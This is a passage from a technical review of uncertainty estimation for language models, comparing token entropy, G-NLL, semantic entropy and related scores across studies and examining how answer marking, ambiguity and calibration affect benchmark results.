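*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports a much starker failure of token entropy. The study used four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five benchmarks of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 91% of the 35 combinations tested, whether the answers were right or wrong. Semantic entropy over five samples was often far higher.

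In Mudgal's main example, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answers a question with four options by choosing "D", at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples give D, A, B, D and C. The distribution of these answers, 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the others, has an entropy of 1.922 bits. Mudgal concludes that the model is certain of each token but not of its answer.

That can't be right if both numbers describe the same distribution. When the whole answer is one letter, the token entropy at that letter equals the entropy over answers. It also equals the entropy over meanings, because each letter has a different meaning. Mudgal puts the probability of each token above 0.999. At that probability, the chance that three or more of five samples differ from "D" is at most one in a hundred million.

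The sampling settings make it even less likely. Mudgal used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.95. If "D" has a probability above 0.95, top-p sampling removes every other letter. Mudgal doesn't specify whether the entropy was measured before or after these filters, but neither order would explain the example, because an entropy of zero means the sampler would keep choosing "D".

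So the samples probably came from a different prompt or a different kind of output than the single answer did. Mudgal doesn't give the prompts, but the single answers took between 2 and 120 tokens, while semantic routing typically took about 640 per question, which equals five samples at the maximum length of 128. If the samples were long passages, the model could have reasoned differently from one to the next and reached different letters, and token entropy measured on a short answer would not reflect that.

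There are also signs that the program which extracted the answers made mistakes:

- One yes/no question has a semantic entropy of 1.371 bits, although two possible answers allow at most 1 bit. Five samples give 1.371 bits if they fall into groups of three, one and one, so the program must have found at least three different "answers".
- A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0% on WinoGrande, where every question has two options and guessing would get about half of them right.

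In the study, sending a question to a larger model when the small one was uncertain raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. But this doesn't show that semantic entropy picked the right questions. In the pair of models with the largest gains, the small model sent 80% of one benchmark's questions to the larger model, and sending a random 80% would also have helped a lot. The accuracies are also noisy, because each benchmark had only 20 to 50 questions. The same SmolLM model, answering alone, scored 70% on WinoGrande in one set of runs and 40% in another.

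A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters gave wrong but consistent answers, so its semantic entropy was near zero and it hardly ever asked for help. This finding doesn't depend on the token entropies.

I wouldn't treat this study as evidence that token entropy fails where semantic entropy works. A convincing test would record the probabilities of the four letters under the same prompt and settings as the samples.

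### Function calls

Tool use gives a cleaner comparison because programs can check whether two outputs are equivalent. In function calling, a model receives a request and a list of functions, such as one that plays songs by a given artist, and must write a call with the right arguments. A wrong call can transfer money or delete data, so a system needs to estimate the model's uncertainty before running the call.

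Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. They used 1,000 requests that the available functions could satisfy. Some needed one call, others needed several, and some came with functions that weren't needed. They also included requests that no available function could satisfy, but kept only the cases where the model made a call anyway, which is always an error.

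The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight models. The entropy scores use ten samples at a temperature of 1.

| Score | Requests that can be satisfied | With impossible requests added |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Negative log-probability per token | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Negative log-probability of the least likely token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, exact text match | 0.72 | 0.74 |
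| Length-normalised entropy | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Length explains some of G-NLL's lead in the first column. Requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and more errors, so the number of tokens alone has an AUROC of 0.61. Within each of the four types of request, the AUROCs of G-NLL and the per-token average differed by at most 0.02. But G-NLL still beat semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.05 within every type, so length doesn't explain all of its lead.

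The usual test for equivalent meaning, an inference classifier, worked poorly on function calls. For one Qwen model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 when the classifier grouped the calls and 0.75 when Ye and colleagues grouped only identical text. They then grouped calls by their syntax trees, so that calls differing only in the order of their named arguments counted as the same. This raised the mean AUROC on the satisfiable requests from 0.72 to 0.74.

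Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 also helped. Semantic entropy with syntax trees then matched or slightly exceeded G-NLL on requests that the functions could satisfy, though it still did worse when impossible requests were included. G-NLL's advantage here is largely that it takes less compute, since semantic entropy with ten samples can do about as well with the right settings.

Function calls leave a model little freedom, so sampling is less informative. The average token probability was 0.97 for function calls and 0.71 for natural-language questions, and ten samples fell into 3.4 groups on average instead of 6.4. In one example, a model looked up the value of Rodin's *The Kiss* and wrongly added the argument "year=1882". Every sample had the same meaning as the greedy call, so semantic entropy indicated no uncertainty, but the slightly lower probability of "year" raised G-NLL.

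If a model writes a wrong argument in a tool call with probability 0.95, ten samples will usually all contain it, so semantic entropy is 0. G-NLL always adds 0.05 nats for that argument, which is enough to rank the call as more uncertain than one with no doubtful tokens.

Ye and colleagues also tried counting only the tokens that decide what a call does, such as function names and argument values, and ignoring those that the syntax requires. This raised G-NLL's mean AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but a paired test across models found no significant advantage. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 0.147 to 0.091.

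When the system withheld the 30% of calls that this adapted score rated most uncertain, accuracy rose from 79% to 86% on the hardest type of request and by about ten percentage points on the sets that included impossible requests. These requests all took a single turn. The study doesn't cover agents that make dozens of calls in a row, which can build on their own earlier mistakes.

### Grouping tokens instead of answers

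Semantic entropy groups complete answers by meaning, so it needs several answers to each question. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) group tokens instead, so they need only one greedy answer.

Before the model answers, their method sorts its vocabulary into 16,000 clusters, using the vectors that represent each token in the model. One cluster contains "TV" and "television", for example, and another contains "buy" and "purchase". For each token in the answer, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in that token's cluster. It also includes any token that matches the start of the remaining text, so "tele" counts towards "television". The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of these totals.

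Suppose a model gives "TV" a probability of 0.45, "television" 0.35 and "radio" 0.20, and writes "TV". Measured by the probability of that token alone, the model's confidence is 45%, but it is 80% if "TV" and "television" are clustered together. Multiplying these clustered totals over a longer answer partly corrects for probability being split between synonyms. The product isn't the exact probability of the answer's meaning, because each total depends on the wording of the tokens before it.

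Similar vectors don't guarantee the same meaning, as with the sentence encoder that gave Paris and Madrid a similarity score of 0.91. Cao and colleagues leave numerals out of the clusters because two numbers can have similar vectors but different values.

The experiments tested the method on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4.1 marking the answers. The sampling methods used five extra answers at a temperature of 0.5. Without its two grouping steps, the method reduces to the probability of the greedy answer, which ranks questions exactly as G-NLL does. The table shows the mean AUROC over the six models.

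| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic token clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.745 |
| Plain probability of the greedy answer | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.714 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.740 | 0.863 | 0.711 |

Token clustering outperformed both plain probability and semantic entropy for every model and dataset, and it needed far less computation than semantic entropy. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, it added 6 seconds of computation over the whole dataset, compared with 1,071 seconds for semantic entropy. Sorting the vocabulary took another 18 minutes, but this is only needed once per model.

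The choice of metric can reverse a result. Cao and colleagues also report the prediction-rejection ratio, following the LM-Polygraph benchmark. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy beats sequence entropy by AUROC (0.774 to 0.740) but loses by the prediction-rejection ratio (0.514 to 0.549). It also loses by that ratio on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that this version of the ratio depends heavily on the order of the most confident answers, and semantic entropy barely distinguishes among answers to questions where all five samples agree.

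### Where the comparisons agree

Aichberger is a joint first author of both the G-NLL paper and the function-calling study, so the most useful independent check comes from Cao and colleagues in Tokyo. Their results fit well with the earlier ones. On TriviaQA, Aichberger and colleagues found that G-NLL averaged 0.725 and discrete semantic entropy 0.692, and Cao and colleagues also found plain probability clearly ahead of semantic entropy. On questions from Google searches, Aichberger and colleagues found the two level, at 0.669 and 0.671, while Cao and colleagues found semantic entropy ahead for all six models.

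This is probably because TriviaQA answers are mostly names with one usual form, while answers to search queries include dates and descriptions, such as "governors and presidents", that can be phrased in several ways. Token clustering also produces a larger gain on Natural Questions (0.041) than on TriviaQA (0.016). How much the wording problem matters therefore depends on the questions.

Across the studies, dividing a single answer's log-probability by its length also rarely helped. It made almost no difference on TriviaQA in the Tokyo group's tests, lowered the AUROC from 0.753 to 0.721 on Natural Questions, and hurt performance more on full sentences and mixed function calls. Length-normalised scores are therefore a weak baseline for a new method.

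Accounting for meaning helps when the test of equivalence suits the output. Syntax trees and token clusters both improved on the original scores, but the inference classifier made semantic entropy much worse on function calls. None of these comparisons used the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained to recognise factual equivalence, which raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.116 in their tests. That gain is several times the average gap between semantic entropy and G-NLL, so a better test of equivalence could still change which of the two performs better.

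## Checks on the benchmarks, from unreliable marking to questions with several right answers

Marking answers differently can also change which uncertainty score performs best. AUROC compares the scores of right and wrong answers, so each answer has to be marked first, and benchmarks have too many answers for people to check them all. Most studies use one of two automatic methods. The first counts an answer as right if its overlap with the reference answer, measured by a score such as ROUGE or BLEU, is above a threshold. The second uses another language model, called a judge, to check whether the answer means the same as the reference.

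### Disagreement about which answers are right

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared these marking methods on common question-answering datasets. The overlap scores disagreed substantially with the judges and often with each other. This is partly because widely used software returns a BLEU score of zero if either text is shorter than four words, and a ROUGE-2 score of zero if either is shorter than two. Most reference answers have only one or two words, so the answer "Paris" gets a BLEU score of zero even if the reference is also "Paris".

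They then tested how much a researcher could make an uncertainty score look better by choosing a favourable marking method. They ranked 14 scores, including answer length alone, and counted how often each one came in the top three. The first column below uses the average over several judges, and the second uses whichever marking method favours that score most.

| Uncertainty score | Share of top-three places, average of judges | Share with the most favourable marking |
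|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |

G-NLL goes from well behind length-normalised semantic entropy to slightly ahead of it. Three of the paper's four authors also proposed G-NLL, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate this problem. The table also partly conflicts with their conclusion that length normalisation is harmful in practically every setting except one. The results for perplexity, the length-normalised counterpart of G-NLL, fit that conclusion, but length normalisation made semantic entropy far more competitive on these datasets.

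Marking errors that occur at random are less of a problem than errors that favour one method. If a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability p, regardless of the answer, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With a true AUROC of 0.80 and an error rate of 10%, the measured AUROC is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74. Such errors move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so they narrow the gaps between methods without changing the expected order.

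This formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive a version without that assumption, which shows that random marking errors distort the measured AUROC more when most answers are right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the judge again errs 10% of the time. It marks 180 answers as wrong, 90 of which are right, and the measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Accuracy this high is common, since several models in Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests answered over 90% of the SQuAD questions correctly.

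A judge's verdict can also change with the prompt, the model or a fresh random sample. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04 on some datasets. That is larger than G-NLL's average lead of 0.014 over discrete semantic entropy in the earlier experiments, although that lead is averaged over 18 settings and so is steadier than one result from one judge.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost only about $40, because each judge only has to output a word or two.

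Their other main remedy is to use tasks where a program can check the answer exactly. They chose code completion, which has unit tests, and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules a program can verify. They also used COLLIE to test the judges, and only the largest ones, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the uncertainty scores in roughly the same order as the exact checks did. A judge that works well on trivia may therefore be unreliable on other tasks.

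To combine the results, they used the Elo system, which rates chess players. Each combination of model and dataset counted as a game between two uncertainty scores, and the one with the higher AUROC won. No score was best at everything, but simple scores were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering, and G-NLL was among the better scores for long pieces of code.

### The length of an answer as a shared bias

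Errors in marking are much more serious when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues show that answer length is one such factor. The most common form of ROUGE penalises extra words, so it tends to mark long answers wrong. G-NLL also rises with length, so it agrees with ROUGE more than it should and looks better at finding errors than it is.

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the six words matches, so precision is 1/6. The whole reference appears in the answer, so recall is 1. The usual ROUGE score combines them as

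2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29,

which is below the common threshold of 0.5, and the correct sentence counts as wrong.

Marking that wrongly rejects long answers can make a useless score look good. Suppose half of a model's answers are single words and half are six-word sentences, and half of each group are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking method rejects every sentence, only the correct single words count as right, and two-thirds of the answers counted as wrong are sentences. The measured AUROC for length rises to 0.83.

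Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect using seven marking methods, eight uncertainty scores, four models and four datasets. They also collected four human verdicts on each of 450 answers. Of the marking methods, language-model judges agreed best with the human verdicts. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score when overlap scores or text-similarity models marked the answers, but it came last when the judges marked them. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same bias inflated the ranking of whole-answer probability in the LM-Polygraph project's 2023 tests.

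Length can be a real signal, though. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments, it ranked in the top three 31% of the time even when several judges' assessments were averaged. Models may ramble when they don't have an answer. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for rambling, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, but a judge can also share a bias with an uncertainty score. The risk is greatest when the same model marks the answers and helps compute the score. Rare words may be another source of bias, since they can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

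### Passing questions to a stronger model

An uncertainty score can let a small, cheap model answer most questions and pass the uncertain ones to a larger model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested semantic entropy for this purpose in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, and much of the paper covers ways a good result can mislead. Their version is close to discrete semantic entropy, but it groups only the final answers extracted from ten samples, so grouping has little variation in wording to remove.

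On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy, which used ten samples and an inference classifier, detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. But longer numbers and more operations make such problems harder, and a simple text-matching rule can count the digits and operations. This count, which uses no language model, detected the errors about as well, with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830.

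The result held up on GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark. With Google's Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters and 250 problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871. Difficulty, measured as the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which a real system wouldn't have, scored 0.649. A second sample of 150 problems gave 0.863 and 0.621. Semantic entropy evidently distinguished between problems of similar difficulty, which an uncertainty score must do to justify the computation it requires.

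The average negative log-probability per token scored only 0.647 on the first sample. Earlier experiments on length normalisation showed why this average is a weak baseline for long reasoning. The study didn't test the summed log-probability, so it doesn't show whether semantic entropy would beat G-NLL on these problems.

A larger model may not fix an error detected in a smaller model's answer. Both models failed on 43% of the first GSM8K sample, so passing those questions to the larger model gained nothing. When Pishehvar and colleagues counted only the questions that the small model got wrong and the large one got right, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.871 to 0.734.

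On GSM8K, a perfect router, which chooses the better model for every question, would have reached 57.2% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for always using the large model. Using semantic entropy to choose which 56% of questions went to the large model gave 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for choosing them at random. On the arithmetic problems, even a perfect router would have gained only 2.1 percentage points over the large model alone, so no uncertainty score could have shown much benefit there.

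If a large-model answer takes 12 times as much compute as a small-model answer, routing on GSM8K with ten samples uses 16.7 units per question, including the escalated questions, while sending every question to the large model uses 12. With five samples, routing uses 11.6 units and has almost the same AUROC. The compute ratio is a guess from the models' sizes, and the routing gain was shown on only one dataset and one pair of models.

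This study also had marking errors. For PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the software searched only the last sentence of each answer for the reference answer. One response said in its first sentence that a man was a politician and described his career in the second, so it was marked wrong. In a small trial, grading the full text raised the larger model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%.

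### Questions with several right answers

Better marking doesn't help when a question or its reference answer is faulty. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in the reference answers or wording of most of them. For a question about what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "(Wild) cat". Another question, about who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", doesn't specify the year.

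Other questions are clear but have more than one right answer. "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?" has two, Elsa and Anna. If a model gives each with probability 0.5, its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. If the model can't tell which of two engineers designed a bridge and gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is also 0.69 nats, even though the model is always right about the princess and wrong about the engineer half the time.

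Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that the world allows several answers. The second kind is epistemic, meaning that the model lacks knowledge. More training data could teach the model who designed the bridge, but *Frozen* would still have more than one princess.

*Entropy Is Not Enough*, a 2025 workshop paper, reported that existing uncertainty scores come close to random when questions have this kind of ambiguity. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, present the fuller version of that work. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

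−Σ p* log p = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The left side is the average negative log-probability the model gives to answers drawn from the true distribution. H(p*) is the entropy of that distribution, which is the uncertainty in the world. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, which the paper treats as the model's lack of knowledge.

They estimate p* by counting how often the key words of a question appear together with each answer in English Wikipedia, and they use a classifier to check that the text supports the answer. For the *Frozen* question, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives p* values of 0.67 and 0.33. The two examples compare as follows.

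| Quantity, in nats | Princess in *Frozen* | Designer of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty in the world | 0.63 | 0 |
| Lack of knowledge | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Tomov and colleagues prove that the model's answer probabilities alone don't determine this split. If the model assigns a distribution p over K answers and the true distribution equals p, the model's lack of knowledge is zero. But if the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, that probability is at most 1/K, so the lack of knowledge is at least log K. Semantic entropy and maximum sequence probability are the same in both cases, since they depend only on p.

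The problem mostly disappears when every question has one right answer. High entropy then means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy is a less reliable sign that the model is right, because the model can be confidently wrong, though this can't happen often if its average loss is low. This helps explain why entropy has done well on benchmarks such as TriviaQA.

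### How far each method fell

Tomov and colleagues added answer probabilities to two existing datasets to create MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). They tested base versions (trained only to predict text) and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They evaluated uncertainty scores by concordance, the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by how much knowledge the model lacks. Like AUROC, concordance is 0.5 for random guessing, but it doesn't require marking answers as right or wrong.

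The table shows concordance averaged over the six models. Ensemble disagreement combines the three model families, so its average covers two ensembles, one base and one instruction-tuned.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the most likely answer, by beam search | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SAR, which weights tokens and answers by meaning | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
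| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe on internal representations | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small network on internal representations | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Iterative prompting checks whether a model's answer changes when the prompt includes a wrong one. Although designed for questions with several answers, it did no better than the other methods. Ensemble disagreement fell the most, from the best score on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA*. If three models are asked for a component of the fire triangle, and one always answers "heat", another "fuel" and the third "oxygen", they disagree as much as possible even though all three are right.

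The problem was worse in larger models. Between the Gemma base models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. To explain this, Tomov and colleagues argue that a small model spreads probability over several answers mostly because it doesn't know which is right, while a large model often does so because several are right.

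These results depend heavily on treating text frequencies as the truth. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally correct, however often Wikipedia mentions each. The definition also gives odd results for a model that always names Elsa. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to an answer that never appears in the samples, so this model's lack of knowledge comes to about 0.89 nats. That is higher than the figure for the model guessing between two engineers, even though the model that names Elsa is never wrong. Instruction-tuned models often behave like this, giving one answer nearly every time even when several are right.

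The near-random figures therefore show that the scores don't measure how far a model is from the frequencies in text, but not that they are as bad at finding wrong answers. There is some evidence that they also get worse at finding wrong answers when questions have several right ones. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced one of the original datasets, found that AUROC fell on such questions. The fall was smaller on AmbigQA, where the ambiguity usually comes from the wording and most questions still call for a single answer.

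Tomov and colleagues' impossibility proof covers only scores computed from the model's distribution over answers alone, but a system can also use the question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty score it tested. Its method needs training questions already labeled for ambiguity. *Fine-grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* instead tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with von Neumann entropy, the quantity behind kernel language entropy.

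When a question's wording is ambiguous, the simplest solution may be to ask the user what they mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for conversational systems. A question about the Canadian prime minister "last year" has no single answer, but one follow-up question would establish which year the user means. A follow-up question doesn't help with the fire triangle question, where the user has left nothing out.

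### Consistent errors

Ambiguous questions can make a model look uncertain when it is right, but it is more dangerous for a model to look certain when it is wrong. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.99. About 90% of the time, ten sampled answers will all be "Sydney", which gives a semantic entropy of zero. G-NLL is only 0.01 nats. Confident copying in translation was the same type of failure.

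Pishehvar and colleagues note that token probabilities can in principle reveal an error that every sample repeats, as G-NLL did with the doubtful argument in a function call. This works only if the model gives the repeated answer a noticeably lower probability than it gives correct answers.

*Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing several language models of similar size. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the gap between how similar answers are within each model and how similar they are across models. If one model always answers "Sydney" and two others always answer "Canberra", each model's answers are consistent, but the first model's differ from the others', so the gap is large.

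Tomov and colleagues' TriviaQA results give this idea some support, since disagreement among three model families had the highest concordance there. But models train on much of the same text and can share a popular misconception, in which case they will all give the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. On questions with several right answers, disagreement between models was uninformative.

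### When answer frequencies match accuracy

How often a model makes consistent errors depends partly on how it was trained. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied whether the frequency of a model's answers matches their accuracy. They sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used a strong language model to shorten each one, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers that have the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that among questions with a confidence of 70%, the most common meaning is right 70% of the time.

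They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a full sentence. This helps methods that count sampled meanings. If a base model gives the same answer in 95% of samples, that answer should be right about 95% of the time, so consistent errors should be fairly rare.

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly use meanings, so this match between confidence and accuracy needs explaining. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it results from the training loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%. If it lowered the probability of its most likely meaning on those questions from 70% to 60%, its average loss per question would fall by at least 0.02 nats. Training should already have made such an easy improvement.

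But the model can make this correction only if it can tell, before it starts to write, how likely it is to express each meaning. For example, it has to lower the probability of the first token in every sentence that leads to "Paris". Knowing this in advance seems feasible for a short factual answer. When a model reasons step by step, though, it usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem, so by this argument its calibration should break down. The experiments confirmed this, even for base models.

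Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning also broke the match between answer frequencies and accuracy. Such training rewards preferred answers instead of minimising the loss on text, so nothing pushes the two to agree. The match is therefore less useful in practice, because most people use instruction-tuned models, often with step-by-step reasoning.

The theory is only partly proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type remains. They offer experiments and proofs of weaker statements for the claims that training finds every easy improvement and that this one is easy whenever a model can predict its own answer.

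Calibration also doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. If a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and 70% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is mixed on whether base or instruction-tuned models give better rankings. In Tomov and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, semantic entropy did better on the base versions of Gemma and Qwen than on the instruction-tuned ones, but slightly worse on the base version of Llama. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that all the uncertainty scores did poorly on base models.

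A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated. Pishehvar and colleagues' GSM8K test used step-by-step reasoning, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to break calibration, and semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.871. A system that only chooses which answers to check can use such a score without calibration, but one that has to state the chance that an answer is right needs graded examples from the same model and task to convert the score into a probability.
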